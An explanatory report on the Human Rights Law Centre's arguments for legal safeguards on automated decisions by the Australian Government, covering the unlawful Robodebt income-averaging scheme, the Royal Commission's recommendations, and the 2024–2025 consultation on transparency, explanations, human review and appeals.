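# The Human Rights Law Centre on legal safeguards for automated decisions by the Australian Government

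## Robodebt and the Royal Commission's call for a law on automation, 2015–2023

The Human Rights Law Centre (HRLC) is an Australian legal advocacy organisation that has campaigned and litigated on human rights since 2006. According to its *Annual Report 2023*, it brings court cases chosen to set a precedent or prompt a change in the law, as well as to win redress for the people involved. It also researches policy, drafts proposals for reform, and lobbies decision-makers directly, through the media and through United Nations human rights bodies. The results it credits to this combined approach include voting rights for people in prison and a successful challenge to the detention of children in adult prisons.

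The HRLC seeks legal safeguards for people when the Australian Government makes decisions about them by computer, among other reforms. The background is Robodebt, an unlawful scheme that raised welfare debts from averaged annual income data between 2015 and 2019. The HRLC criticised the scheme in 2019. In July 2023 the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), a public inquiry with powers to compel evidence, recommended that the government consider a consistent law on automation.

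### Automated decisions and the two kinds of review

Automated decision-making (ADM) is the use of a computer system to make all or part of an administrative decision, or to recommend or guide one. In the Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making*, a Senate committee also counted systems that automate some of the fact-finding behind a decision.

ADM need not involve artificial intelligence. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Use of automated decision-making by government* (2024), most federal ADM uses fairly simple fixed rules, and a typical program calculates a payment rate from a formula in legislation. Robodebt was also a simple system of this kind. The lawyer Raymond Sun, quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, said it "was not technically an AI system".

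Since 2001, social security law has let the head of the responsible department arrange for computer programs to make decisions. The Attorney-General's Department found 46 pieces of primary legislation with provisions authorising automated decision-making. Parliament had passed these provisions one at a time over many years, and only some include safeguards.

A person can challenge a federal decision in two main ways. In merits review, an official or tribunal considers the decision afresh and can replace it with the correct or preferable one. For most of the Robodebt years, that tribunal was the Administrative Appeals Tribunal (AAT). In judicial review, a court decides only whether the decision was lawful, not whether it was the best one available. Robodebt recipients used both, with very different effects.

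### How Robodebt raised a debt

Before 2015 the Department of Human Services, which paid benefits through Centrelink, already compared the earnings people declared with the earnings their employers reported to the Australian Taxation Office. Officers treated a mismatch as a reason to investigate, and each year they reviewed about 20,000 files with the largest discrepancies and the strongest likelihood of overpayment. They contacted the recipient and, if that did not settle the matter, required pay details from the employer. According to the Royal Commission, quoted in LSJ's *Crude cruel and unlawful robodebt royal commission findings*, they averaged income "relatively seldom, usually by agreement with the recipient".

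Robodebt turned the mismatch into the evidence. Justice Murphy (2021), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)*, set out the process when he approved the first settlement of a class action over the scheme:

1. The system took the income that employers had reported to the tax office and spread it evenly over the fortnights of the period under review.
2. It compared each averaged fortnight with the income the person had declared to Centrelink for that fortnight.
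3. Where the comparison indicated an overpayment, the system sent the person a letter asking them to confirm or update the income figures by a deadline.
4. If the person supplied too little information to explain the difference, or none, the system assumed that the averaged figures were the person's real income.
5. It recalculated the benefit on that assumption and sent a debt notice. The department could then collect by such means as taking the person's tax refund, and could add a penalty.

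The fourth step shifted the burden of proof from the department to the recipient, who had to show that no debt existed, sometimes with payslips from five years earlier. The department's website had told people to keep payslips for six months, according to the overview of the Royal Commission's report, reprinted by the law blog barnoldlaw in *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023). The overview also records that staff left the compliance division's telephone number off the letters to push people online. Some recipients logged on and confirmed the employer's annual figure, which was correct, without any warning that the system would then average it and bill them.

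Most recipients did not respond, and the department had reason to know this because only about 40 per cent had made contact in pilots in 2015. By late January 2017, 99,404 people, or 76 per cent of those put through the online system, had debts based on averaging. The Royal Commission found that nobody could understand how the department had calculated the debts, because the notices gave no explanation.

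A simplified example shows how the error arose. A person earns $2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses the job and spends the other 13 fortnights of the year on benefits with no earnings at all. Suppose the benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar of fortnightly income above a free area of $150. The person declares everything accurately and receives the full benefit while out of work, as the law intends. The tax office holds one number for the year, $26,000. Divided by 26, it puts $1,000 of income into every fortnight, including the 13 in which the person earned nothing. For each of those fortnights the system calculates:

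($1,000 − $150) × 50% = $425 overpaid

Over 13 fortnights that makes a debt of $5,525, although the true debt is zero. A 10 per cent penalty, which the scheme could add automatically, would have raised the total to $6,077.50.

Both figures in this example are accurate, and the debt comes entirely from spreading the income evenly. The calculation would have been correct for someone on the same wage all year, or for the person in the example if the employer had reported the exact dates of the job. But employers did not have to state the period more precisely than the financial year, so the errors fell on people with intermittent or uneven work. Peter Whiteford, who wrote an expert report for the Royal Commission, pointed out in Austaxpolicy that students were especially exposed because the academic year and the tax year do not coincide.

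### Why the debts were unlawful

The Social Security Act 1991 bases the relevant benefits on what a person earns each fortnight, so that people get help in the fortnights when they are short of money. An annual total cannot prove what someone earned in a particular fortnight. Justice Murphy therefore declared debt decisions invalid where the benefit depended on fortnightly income and the Commonwealth relied solely on averaged tax data, with no evidence that the person had probably earned at a constant rate.

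The debts were invalid because of the evidence used to calculate them, and an officer working by hand from the same evidence would have produced the same debts. A manual version of the scheme in 2015 did rely on the same data when people failed to respond. Automation increased the volume and removed the officer who might have rung the employer. From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notifications a week, equal to the number of files it had previously reviewed in a year.

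In late 2014, before the scheme began, in-house lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for welfare policy, warned that averaging might not be consistent with the legislation. A February 2015 brief to ministers noted the department's advice that the law would have to change. The proposal that went to Cabinet weeks later did not mention averaging and stated that no legislation was needed. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues while that proposal was being prepared, and that in 2017 another had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies. It cleared four other people of corrupt conduct.

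Recipients could seek review of their debts, and the debt letters mentioned this. By the end of May 2017, the AAT had rejected averaging in about 29 decisions. The department followed the tribunal's directions in those cases but kept using averaging in others. It did not appeal, although an appeal would have produced a ruling on the method. Because the AAT did not publish first-tier decisions, other recipients could not learn from them. Justice Murphy thought the Commonwealth could have avoided the hardship by heeding those decisions or testing them in court.

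Two applications for judicial review in 2019 finally prompted the government to act. In the first, Masterton, the department recalculated the debt as nil, hoping to end the case without a ruling, but it also asked the Solicitor-General for advice. In September he advised that averaged data could not establish a debt without further evidence of steady earnings. In the second, Amato, the Commonwealth consented in November to a declaration that the debt was invalid. Merits review had worked for the few people who reached it but had not ended the scheme, so a law that only guaranteed access to review would not have stopped Robodebt.

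### Scale and cost

The Commonwealth unlawfully asserted debts of at least $1.763 billion (Australian dollars throughout) against about 433,000 people, and recovered about $751 million from roughly 381,000 of them. Justice Beach (2026), in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, repeated those figures in June 2026. The class action covered a larger group of about 648,000 people, including many whose debts the department had worked out from payslips or bank statements they supplied.

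The government cancelled the averaged debts and undertook to refund what it had collected. Under the 2021 settlement it paid a further $112 million, which the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement* describes as interest for some class members. Documents that the Royal Commission later made public supported a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful or had been recklessly indifferent to whether it was. Justice Beach approved a second settlement of up to $548.5 million, including $475 million in compensation. This settlement also covers people who suffered psychiatric illness after the death of someone close to them, if a Robodebt materially contributed to the death.

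Ministers expected the budget package containing Robodebt to save $1.7 billion over five years. According to the Australian Greens' *Robodebt*, the Royal Commission put the scheme's net cost at $565 million. That figure dates from 2023, and the second settlement could nearly double it.

### Recommendations 17.1 and 17.2

Two of the Royal Commission's recommendations deal with ADM in general. The government formally accepted both in November 2023, but was more guarded in the detail of its response (Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet, *Government Response*, 2023).

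| What the Royal Commission recommended | What the government undertook |
|---|---|
| **17.1:** The Commonwealth "should consider legislative reform" to create a consistent legal framework for automation in government services | It "will consider opportunities for legislative reform" to that end |
| **17.1:** A clear path to review for people affected by automated decisions | The reform work will include "consideration of" review pathways |
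| **17.1:** Information on departmental websites that ADM is in use, with a plain-language explanation of how it works | Consideration of transparency about the use of ADM and how it operates, with no mention of websites or plain language |
| **17.1:** Business rules and algorithms made available for independent expert scrutiny | Consideration of transparency "to enable independent scrutiny", with no undertaking to release rules or algorithms |
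| **17.2:** Consider a new or expanded body with power to monitor and audit ADM, covering its technical aspects, fairness, bias and usability | It "will consider establishing a body, or expanding the functions of an existing body" |

Recommendation 17.1 was only to consider legislation, so the government could accept it in full and never introduce a bill. But the Royal Commission wrote that the three safeguards "should" exist wherever the government uses ADM, and did not make them conditional on a new law. In its response, the government included them among the things it would consider.

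The Government did make some firmer promises. It undertook to ensure that automation in service delivery had "appropriate oversight", whatever it decided about a new body. It also pointed to privacy reforms it had already agreed to, which would require organisations to state in their privacy policies what kinds of personal information they use in automated decisions with a legal or similarly significant effect. The reforms would also give individuals a right to ask for meaningful information about how such decisions are made.

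The recommendations are uneven when tested against Robodebt. If the government had published a plain-language account of averaging in 2016, recipients and their lawyers could have seen at once what the notices concealed, so the publication items look like the strongest part of 17.1. The case for an auditor is harder to judge. The Ombudsman examined Robodebt's business rules in 2017 and reported that they accurately captured the legislative requirements. They did not, and officials had misled him. A new auditor with the same access to the same people might have done no better, which is presumably why the Royal Commission separately proposed a statutory duty on public servants to assist the Ombudsman's investigations.

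Neither recommendation requires a person to make or check an automated decision. Sun nonetheless took the report's basic message to be that "there should have been a human in the loop". That reading fits the scheme's history better than the text of Recommendation 17.1.

It was unclear from the start how far the government had committed itself. In the introduction to its response, it stated that it had "committed to developing a comprehensive and consistent legal framework" for ADM, which went further than its answer to recommendation 17.1. When the Attorney-General's Department opened a public consultation a year later, it was already leading work on that framework, but described the government's commitment as one to "considering opportunities for legislative reform".

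## The HRLC's argument from human rights law, 2019–2024

The HRLC objected to automated welfare decisions four years before the Royal Commission reported. In mid-2019 it made a submission to Philip Alston, the United Nations Special Rapporteur on extreme poverty and human rights, for his report on digital technology in welfare systems. Its main example was ParentsNext, which required some parents on welfare to attend appointments and complete other tasks to keep their payments. The submission also criticised Robodebt. Privacy International, in *We read all the submissions sent to the UN Special Rapporteur* (2019), counted 56 submissions from around the world and found discrimination was perhaps the most common concern.

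### Automated penalties in 2019

The government enforced ParentsNext through the Targeted Compliance Framework, a highly automated system of sanctions introduced in July 2018. In *Supercharging discrimination*, HRLC lawyer Monique Hurley explained how it worked. Everyone began in a green zone. People who missed a required task moved through a warning zone and a penalty zone, with increasingly heavy sanctions. The computer could suspend a payment before anyone had asked whether the person had a good reason or could still buy food, and people had no right to a waiver for financial hardship. One in five people whose payments stopped later turned out to have a valid reason. Some single mothers lost their payments for missing appointments that their job service providers had forgotten to tell them about.

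Hurley also argued that a computer does not end discrimination by treating every case alike. ParentsNext had an "intensive" stream for regions where many Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people received the parenting payment, and by the end of 2018 parents in that stream were losing payments more often. Software that applied the rules without error would still have reproduced the bias in who had to follow them. Hurley wanted the government to scrap both ParentsNext and the compliance framework.

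The Human Rights Law Centre invoked the rights to social security and freedom from discrimination. In its *Computer-controlled penalties and robo-debt come with a devastating human impact*, Hurley described social security as a human right that should not depend on where people live or the colour of their skin. In another 2019 submission, to the UN Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, it linked its criticism of ParentsNext to two treaties. The International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights protects the right to social security. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights prohibits discrimination in any social security laws a state passes.

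On Robodebt, Hurley accused the government of bullying people into paying debts they did not owe. The department's general manager, Hank Jongen, replied in SBS's *Issues with robo-debt flagged with the UN* that the Commonwealth Ombudsman had reviewed the system and found it in line with the law. Officials had misled the Ombudsman during that review. When it announced its submission, the HRLC did not argue that averaging breached the Social Security Act, the argument that defeated the scheme five months later.

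Pro Bono Australia's *Welfare automation prioritises 'efficiency over human rights'* (2019) reported that the HRLC wanted governments to apply human rights when they developed, adopted and evaluated future welfare technology, and to involve the affected groups in the design. Alston's report that October called Robodebt a "fiasco". Hurley responded in the HRLC's *UN expert warns Australia, calls robo-debt a 'fiasco'* that the scheme "must be canned".

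### How a Human Rights Act would apply

On 14 July 2023, a week after the Royal Commission reported, the HRLC used Robodebt to argue for a much broader reform, a national Human Rights Act, in its *Submission to the Parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights* (2023). It usually called the Act a Charter. The federal government had declined to introduce one in 2010 and set up a system of parliamentary scrutiny instead (Chen, 2024). The HRLC presented Robodebt as a case study in what happens without such an Act, and blamed poor political leadership, a dysfunctional bureaucracy and the pursuit of efficiency at the expense of rights. The case study did not discuss the Royal Commission's proposals on automation, and none of the submission's six recommendations concerned ADM.

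Its proposals would still affect automated decisions, at three points.

Bills and legislative instruments already need a statement on whether they are compatible with human rights, which the parliamentary committee then reviews. The HRLC wanted to keep and strengthen this check, but conceded that the check had had limited success in stopping harmful laws. As evidence, it cited Fletcher's *Human Rights Scrutiny in the Australian Parliament*, a 2022 report it had commissioned. The welfare cases support its assessment. According to Hurley, the committee had found the Targeted Compliance Framework likely to be incompatible with Australia's obligations, and the framework was still running in 2019. Robodebt went to Cabinet as a proposal that needed no legislation, so the committee had no bill on averaging to check.

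Public authorities would have a duty to act compatibly with human rights and to properly consider those rights when making decisions. The duty would cover ministers, agencies and private bodies performing public functions, probably including the companies that ran ParentsNext appointments. The people most affected by a decision would have a right to take part in it, much as the HRLC had asked in 2019.

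A government may limit most rights if the limit is reasonable, necessary and proportionate. Under that test, officials planning Robodebt would have had to explain why they needed to presume a debt from averaged income when their own staff had previously obtained pay details from employers. Requiring a department to answer that question seems useful. But a computer program cannot give "proper consideration" to anything, so presumably officials would have to do so when they designed and approved the system, or a person would have to do so before the decision took effect. The HRLC did not address this when it described the duty to give proper consideration.

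A person seeking a remedy could ask the agency to reconsider, complain to the Australian Human Rights Commission, or go to court. The Commission would try to settle the complaint by conciliation. Courts could set decisions aside, order an agency to act or stop acting, and award damages. They could not strike down an Act of Parliament, but they would have to interpret it compatibly with human rights where reasonably possible.

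The HRLC wanted people to be able to sue directly for a breach. Under the Victorian and Queensland human rights Acts, a person must first have some other legal claim. The HRLC said direct claims had not caused a significant rise in litigation elsewhere, but the only work it cited for this dates from 2005.

The HRLC also wanted people to be able to sue on behalf of a group, and public interest organisations to be able to start cases where appropriate. For Robodebt, this could have mattered more than the new rights. In the Masterton case, the department cancelled the debt to avoid a ruling. That tactic would have been much harder to use against an organisation challenging the method on behalf of everyone.

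In the HRLC's *A Charter of Human Rights will ensure everyone is treated with dignity*, chief executive Caitlin Reiger called a Human Rights Act "essential to preventing the next Robodebt-like failure". The submission itself is more cautious, acknowledging in a footnote that its analysis of the case studies is speculative because there was no draft law to apply to them. Officials who pressed on with Robodebt despite their own lawyers' warning might have done the same after a warning about human rights. An Act would most likely have changed the outcome, if at all, by leading to an earlier court case.

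There is also little Australian experience to draw on, because none of the three existing Acts, in Victoria, Queensland and the Australian Capital Territory, protects the right to social security. The HRLC proposed including the right in the national Act but, as a first step, limiting courts to asking whether the government had acted reasonably within its available resources.

The state Acts show how a rights claim can succeed without a court. Daney Faddoul, who worked on the HRLC's campaign for a national Act, gave Zaman and Caburian an example, reported in *Strengthening human rights protection in Australia*. A survivor of domestic violence in Queensland faced eviction from social housing because her former partner had breached the lease. With help from a tenants' organisation, she raised her rights with the housing provider, which reconsidered and reversed the eviction. This worked because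 someone at the provider could listen and change the decision. A parent whose payment a computer has suspended needs such a person too, so a Human Rights Act would not be much use in everyday cases without human review.

The parliamentary committee recommended a national Human Rights Act in May 2024. The government had not responded by early 2025, according to Zaman and Caburian.

### The 2024 submission on artificial intelligence

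In the same month, the HRLC made a separate argument to a Senate inquiry into AI. Its author was a senior lawyer at the organisation, David Mejia-Canales (2024), in *Inquiry on Adopting Artificial Intelligence*. He wanted human rights law to be the foundation of AI regulation, and his argument runs as follows:

1. Discussions of AI regulation usually give ethics precedence over human rights. But there is no global consensus on how ethics applies to AI, so companies and public bodies that rely on it alone may not know what their responsibilities are. Ethics also has no mechanism for holding anyone to account.
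2. Human rights law has established norms with international legitimacy, as well as mechanisms for implementation, oversight and accountability. It should therefore stand alongside ethics, not behind it.
3. Australia has already accepted these norms. It is a party to the major human rights treaties, and the UN Human Rights Council has resolved that people's rights apply online as they do offline. Businesses do not have the same treaty obligations, but UN principles call on them to respect human rights and to assess their own impact.
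4. Australia should therefore consider "risk-based" regulation of AI grounded in those rights, with stricter obligations for systems that could do more harm.

The first two steps rely heavily on a 2023 Chatham House paper by Kate Jones. They are persuasive as a criticism of voluntary ethics codes, but the claim about accountability needs qualifying. The HRLC itself had argued in its 2023 submission that treaty commitments alone were "not enough to change outcomes" and that people needed a domestic law they could enforce. Without one, someone harmed by an automated decision in Australia benefits little from the accountability that Mejia-Canales attributes to human rights law. Yet he did not ask for a Human Rights Act in the 2024 submission.

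The last step is also weaker than it seems, because a regulator that ranks systems by risk may accept some harm in return for a benefit, while a right is supposed to protect each person even when the total benefit is large. The two approaches can be combined, as in the European Union's AI Act, his leading model. The Act bans systems that pose an unacceptable risk, such as social scoring, and imposes strict obligations on high-risk ones, including those used in public services. Limited-risk systems need only be transparent, and minimal-risk systems such as spam filters are largely unregulated.

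His other foreign models were a Brazilian bill with a similar structure and Canada's proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act. He called all three "world-leading examples" in the Human Rights Law Centre's *Albanese Government should draw on human rights principles to mitigate risks*. The EU's Act entered into force in August 2024. Brazil's Senate passed its bill that December, but Canada's lapsed in January 2025 when the parliamentary session ended.

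The submission contains much less on government decisions. Mejia-Canales noted that AI could affect public decisions "which may be subject to judicial review", and that this needed careful thought to guarantee accountability and transparency. His only recommendation was that Parliament consider risk-based regulation grounded in human rights. He did not say what an agency should disclose, when a person should review a decision, or how a court could examine a decision made by an opaque system.

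The focus on AI leaves a larger gap. Robodebt used fixed rules, as does most federal ADM, so a law confined to AI would probably cover neither. The inquiry was about AI, which partly explains the focus, but Canada had a more relevant model in its Directive on Automated Decision-Making, in place since 2019. The directive applies to government decisions whether or not the system uses AI, and requires human review for certain high-risk uses. The Senate committee discussed it in its report, but Mejia-Canales did not mention it.

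### What rights leave open, and what the Senate committee recommended

If Australia had a Human Rights Act and an agency wanted to automate a welfare payment, the right to social security would give the agency's officials a reason not to cut people off arbitrarily. The officials would still have to decide what error rate to accept, which cases to send to a human officer, and what to write in a debt notice.

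The Australian Council of Social Service (ACOSS), which represents community welfare organisations, raised a version of this problem with the Senate inquiry. It saw value in assessing ADM against human rights, but thought the standards would have to be more detailed than existing high-level principles on AI. It suggested starting with the Ombudsman's guidelines on ADM, which advise on matters such as decisions where the law gives the decision-maker discretion.

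In 2021, the Australian Human Rights Commission had proposed connecting the two levels by legally requiring an assessment before the government used AI to make administrative decisions. The assessment would examine whether the system complied with human rights law, had a basis in legislation and allowed for appropriate human review. Officials would at least have to answer the practical questions before launch, although this proposal was also limited to AI.

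The objection is a good reason not to rely on a Human Rights Act alone, but a weaker reason not to have one, because an agency could follow detailed rules on notices, explanations and reviews and still run a programme like ParentsNext. The HRLC's main complaint about ParentsNext was whom it targeted and what it demanded of them.

The Senate committee reported in late 2024 and approached ADM mainly through administrative law, which governs how officials make decisions. In the report's ADM chapter, it concluded that automated decisions should meet the principles that already apply to human ones, that significant decisions must be transparent and explainable, and that the people affected should have a right to an explanation. The committee acknowledged support for rights-based regulation, including a call by the advocacy group Digital Rights Watch for a Human Rights Act, but did not mention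 human rights in either of its recommendations on ADM.

The first of these was to carry out the privacy reforms the government had already agreed to. The second was to implement the Royal Commission's recommendations 17.1 and 17.2, drawing on the consultation the Attorney-General's Department had just opened. In August 2024 the department had told the committee that it had not yet comprehensively audited automated decision-making across the federal government.

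## What safeguards the law should require: the consultation of 2024–2025

The consultation on a law for automated decisions ran from 13 November 2024 to 15 January 2025. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* (2024), it drew more than 40 submissions, and officials also spoke with 46 stakeholders, including welfare groups, lawyers and business bodies. It is unclear whether the HRLC made a submission, since the department published responses only with consent. The HRLC's earlier documents answer some, but not all, of the consultation's questions.

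### What the department proposed

The consultation paper covered all federal ADM, from fixed rules to machine learning, including the simple systems that the HRLC's 2024 submission on AI had largely left out. It also discussed steps before the final decision, such as a computer fetching records for an officer or recommending a result that the officer approves with no real analysis. The Attorney-General's Department thought that some of these steps influence the outcome so strongly that they may need the same safeguards as a final decision. It considered covering every "administrative action", such as investigating or monitoring someone, but warned that agencies would then bear costs for steps with no direct effect on anyone's rights.

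The department's options covered each stage of an automated system's life. Before launch, an agency would assess the risks, including those to privacy and human rights. Once the system was running, the agency would audit it, keep records and update it when the law changed. In individual cases, the agency could notify the person, give reasons, refer some cases to an officer and let an officer replace a wrong result. Afterwards, the person could seek merits review. The department wanted safeguards at the early stages because Robodebt had shown how much harm a scheme can do before complaints and appeals stop it.

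The Law Council of Australia, which represents the legal profession, praised the consultation paper as "robust and thoughtful" and considered a new framework essential. Others disagreed with the department, or with each other, about how far each safeguard should go.

### Transparency

The HRLC's argument for transparency was about AI. Mejia-Canales wrote that the opacity of AI systems hinders public understanding and oversight, and in an HRLC statement he called for laws to make the technology and the corporations behind it "transparent and accountable to people". The argument applies equally to simple software if the agency keeps the software's rules secret.

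The least demanding option is for an agency to announce that it uses ADM. Under a 2024 Act on a register of text-message senders, for example, the regulator's chair must publish the fact that an ADM arrangement exists and list the legal provisions it covers, but a Robodebt recipient would have learned very little from such a notice.

The department suggested that agencies might report statistics on their use of ADM to a central registry. The Information Commissioner has since recommended that agencies publish a list of the decisions they use ADM for, with examples, according to Mondaq's *Automated decision-making and public reporting*. Welfare lawyers could use this list to identify systems to ask about, though they would still need the rules behind them.

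The Royal Commission wanted agencies to make business rules and algorithms available to independent experts. The department was concerned that fraudsters could design claims to satisfy published rules, hackers could learn about weak points, and suppliers could lose trade secrets. It added that most people would not understand the code and that some AI systems have no written rules to publish. It suggested that agencies could instead publish the principles behind an algorithm, or case studies of how it works.

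The Australian Information Industry Association (AIIA), which represents technology companies, did not want agencies to publish their algorithms and preferred audits instead. Its *Submission on Use of Automated Decision-Making by Government Consultation Paper* (2025) supported disclosing general methods, notifying individuals and reporting error rates every year.

This argument is strong for software that selects cases for fraud investigation, because publishing the warning signs would show people what to avoid. It is much weaker for rules that determine what someone is owed, because Parliament has already published those rules in legislation and the agency's version should match them. Robodebt's central rule was that if a person did not explain the difference, the year's income was treated as if it had arrived in equal fortnightly amounts. Publishing that rule would have given fraudsters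 little help, and a welfare lawyer could have quickly checked it against the Act.

Audits are still useful, but an auditor depends on what officials disclose, as the Ombudsman found in 2017. Error rates have a similar weakness, because an agency can count only the errors it recognises. When a Robodebt recipient did not reply, the department assumed the averaged figures were right, so it would have counted many of its mistakes as correct debts.

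The Freedom of Information Act 1982 offers a possible model for handling sensitive information. It requires most agencies to publish the operational information they use in decisions affecting the public. An agency can withhold some material if disclosure would, for example, make its audits less effective, but for many of these exemptions it must also weigh the public interest in release. A similar test in an ADM law would let an agency protect its fraud checks without hiding its payment rules. But the publication duty was in force during Robodebt, and recipients still could not find out how the department had calculated their debts.

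Notifying individuals is less contentious. The Australian Human Rights Commission, a statutory body separate from the HRLC, supported it, as did the AIIA. The department accepted the general principle, since people do not normally search legislation or government websites to find out whether a computer decided their case. But it worried that agencies would send so many notices about minor decisions that people would stop reading them.

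The department suggested that an agency could notify people before they apply or when it informs them of the decision. Hurley had objected in 2019 that a computer could suspend welfare payments without notice. If an agency notifies people only when it suspends their payments, it is too late for them to prevent the suspension.

### Explanation

A person who knows that a computer raised a debt still needs to know the reasons for the debt. Australian common law gives no general right to reasons for a government decision, but legislation lets people ask for them if they are entitled to challenge the decision in the Administrative Review Tribunal (ART), which replaced the AAT in 2024, or under the Administrative Decisions (Judicial Review) Act 1977 (ADJR Act).

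The Australian Human Rights Commission wanted a right to reasons for automated decisions. The Attorney-General's Department acknowledged that a new duty to give reasons would address the Royal Commission's view that people should understand these decisions, but thought it would often duplicate existing rights. The HRLC had asked for transparency without setting out what an explanation should contain.

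The department's objection does not account for people who never ask for reasons. Most Robodebt recipients did not respond to the first letter, so a right to request reasons would not have helped them. If the law had required the debt notice to include the reasons, everyone who opened it would have received them.

A usable explanation has to give the facts, the rule and the calculation. In the earlier example, a person earned $26,000 in half a year and spent the other half on benefits. The notice would need to state that the department took the annual figure from the tax office, divided it by 26 and assumed the person earned $1,000 every fortnight, even when they had declared nothing. It would also need to show how that assumption produced an overpayment of $425 a fortnight and list the evidence that could correct it. With that information, most people could spot the mistake without a lawyer.

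Machine learning makes this much harder. The department gave the example of a payment that the law allows only for charitable purposes. An agency could train a model on past applications and decisions, then use it to infer whether a new application qualifies. Even the programmers may be unable to explain a particular result. They might be able to show that the application resembled others that officers had refused, but that is not a finding that its purpose is uncharitable, and it gives the applicant nothing to respond to.

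An officer could write the reasons instead, but an officer who starts from the model's answer may only look for ways to justify it. For a refusal, the agency would need someone to apply the legal test independently, which removes much of the saving from automation. The model might still be useful for approving straightforward applications and sorting the rest.

### Human review

The Human Rights Law Centre's clearest position on safeguards is about the role of people. "We should not lose sight of the need for human empathy," Hurley said in the Centre's 2019 statement on welfare automation, adding that computers could not supply it. Hurley also argued that automation leaves nobody at the agency personally responsible, so individuals have to get mistakes fixed, even those they didn't make.

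ACOSS raised a similar concern with the 2024 Senate inquiry rather than in this consultation. Its *Submission to the Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence* (2024) proposed a rule that a human being must make any government decision that adversely affects a person and engages their basic needs or rights. It also proposed that people should be able to seek review of decisions in this area and receive procedural fairness, including a chance to respond.

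The department suggested a narrower version for particularly sensitive decisions, in which the computer could grant benefits but would refer possible refusals and penalties to an officer. It then raised the objection that if the law leaves no discretion, the officer must reach the same result as the computer, so the referral adds cost and delay without changing the outcome.

This objection assumes that the computer has the facts right. The Robodebt calculation involved no discretion, but an officer could still have changed the result by asking the employer for the dates of the job. The objection works for decisions where nobody disputes the facts, such as refusing an applicant whose birth certificate shows they are under 18, but not for a debt inferred from incomplete records.

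Cost is a better objection to the ACOSS rule. If an officer had had to decide every Robodebt case, the scheme would have run only as fast as staff could work and produced much less of the expected saving. But given what Robodebt eventually cost, giving up that saving might have been cheaper overall.

Discretionary decisions need a stricter approach. The Commonwealth Ombudsman told the consultation that agencies should not automate a decision if doing so would breach the basic principles of administrative law, such as legality and fairness, or their legal duties on privacy and human rights. For example, if the law lets an official waive a debt because of hardship, a program that refuses every applicant above a set income replaces the official's judgement with a cut-off that Parliament did not enact. The department also recognised this danger, but it left open the option of having a computer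 determine objective elements of a discretionary decision, such as a person's age, while an officer exercises the judgement.

Human review is also useless if the reviewer can only confirm the computer's answer. The Attorney-General's Department set out three forms that a power to replace a decision could take:

- An officer could replace an incorrect decision with the only one that the facts and law allow. This suits decisions without discretion.
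- An officer could replace an undesirable decision with a preferable one. This suits discretionary decisions, where several outcomes may be lawful.
- An officer could make only certain replacements, for instance those that favour the person. This protects people who ask for a check from ending up worse off.

Most existing ADM laws do not require an officer to replace a decision after finding an error. The department suggested a duty to consider replacing it, which would leave the agency some flexibility. That duty seems too weak when a payment has been wrongly suspended. The department found that most ADM laws do not specify when a new decision takes effect, and that the rules differ widely among those that do. If it takes effect only from the day the officer makes it, a mother who went three weeks without money would have her payments restored but would not be paid for those weeks.

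### Appeals and the meaning of a "decision"

In its 2023 submission on a Human Rights Act, the Human Rights Law Centre criticised a system in which people campaign for years to get a public inquiry. It wanted people to be able to take legal action "when (or even before) the abuse happens", and described an effective remedy as a human right in itself. Its proposed Act would have created new legal claims, while the consultation dealt mainly with merits review.

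The department offered three options for review. The first was both internal review by the agency and external review by the ART for every automated decision, and the second was external review alone. The third was external review only where the law would already provide it for a decision made by a person. This last option avoids overlap with existing appeals but preserves every gap in them. It would have made no difference to Robodebt, because the people it affected already had a right to go to the tribunal.

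Judicial review raises an odder problem, which the consultation paper did not discuss. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a taxpayer received a letter that appeared to accept a lump sum covering his tax debt and the interest on it. A template system had generated the letter from information entered by an officer, who had not checked the wording. The taxpayer paid the lump sum, but the tax office later pursued him for the interest.

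The Full Federal Court held by two to one that the letter did not contain a decision to waive the interest. According to the majority, a decision requires both a mental process of reaching a conclusion and an outward expression of it, and no official had concluded that the interest should be waived. Justice Kerr dissented, partly because automated systems increasingly produce outcomes without that mental process.

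If courts apply the majority's reasoning to a fully automated refusal, the person affected may have no "decision" to challenge under the ADJR Act and no right to reasons under it. An agency could also disown a favourable letter that a person had relied on, as happened to the taxpayer.

Parliament can avoid this with a simple provision that treats a computer's decision as one made by the head of the department, as it has done in social security law. *Pintarich* matters most where no such provision applies. Courts can also review the actions of federal officials under powers that do not depend on the ADJR Act's definition, but these are harder for a person without a lawyer to use.

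*Use of ADM by Government* (2025), by the Human Technology Institute at the University of Technology Sydney, has a section on clarifying what counts as a reviewable decision under the ADJR Act. The HRLC did not address this question in its 2024 submission, although it had raised the effect of AI on decisions open to judicial review.

Even if the law treated a computer's output as an official's decision, courts might still be unable to review some outputs. Under a 1990 High Court case, *Australian Broadcasting Tribunal v Bond*, a reviewable decision must generally be final, or "operative and determinative". A risk score that prompts an investigation would probably not qualify. A person could challenge the score as part of a case against any resulting debt, but if the investigation leads to no further action after six stressful months, there may be no decision to review.

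The department could close this gap by extending the law to all administrative action, though this would have the drawback it had identified. A compromise would be to cover any automated step that changes a person's payments, imposes a demand or exposes them to investigation, but not software that sorts a minister's mail.

### Systemic errors and enforcement

Even a perfect right of appeal leaves it to individuals to find the fault. Terry Carney, a welfare law scholar, rejected averaging in several Robodebt cases in 2017 as a member of the AAT. In *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* (2026), he argues that the reforms since Robodebt, including those still under consideration, protect individual rights better. He finds their potential against systemic harm promising but untested, and thinks they do little about the deeper structural causes, so he wants broader measures.

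The tribunal's record supports his concern about relying on individual rights, since the department obeyed each ruling against averaging but kept using the method on everyone else. Better notices and explanations would have produced more appeals. Enough appeals might have forced the department to stop, but it could also have kept conceding cases one at a time. The HRLC's proposal to let organisations sue on behalf of a group would have helped more here than any of its views on human empathy.

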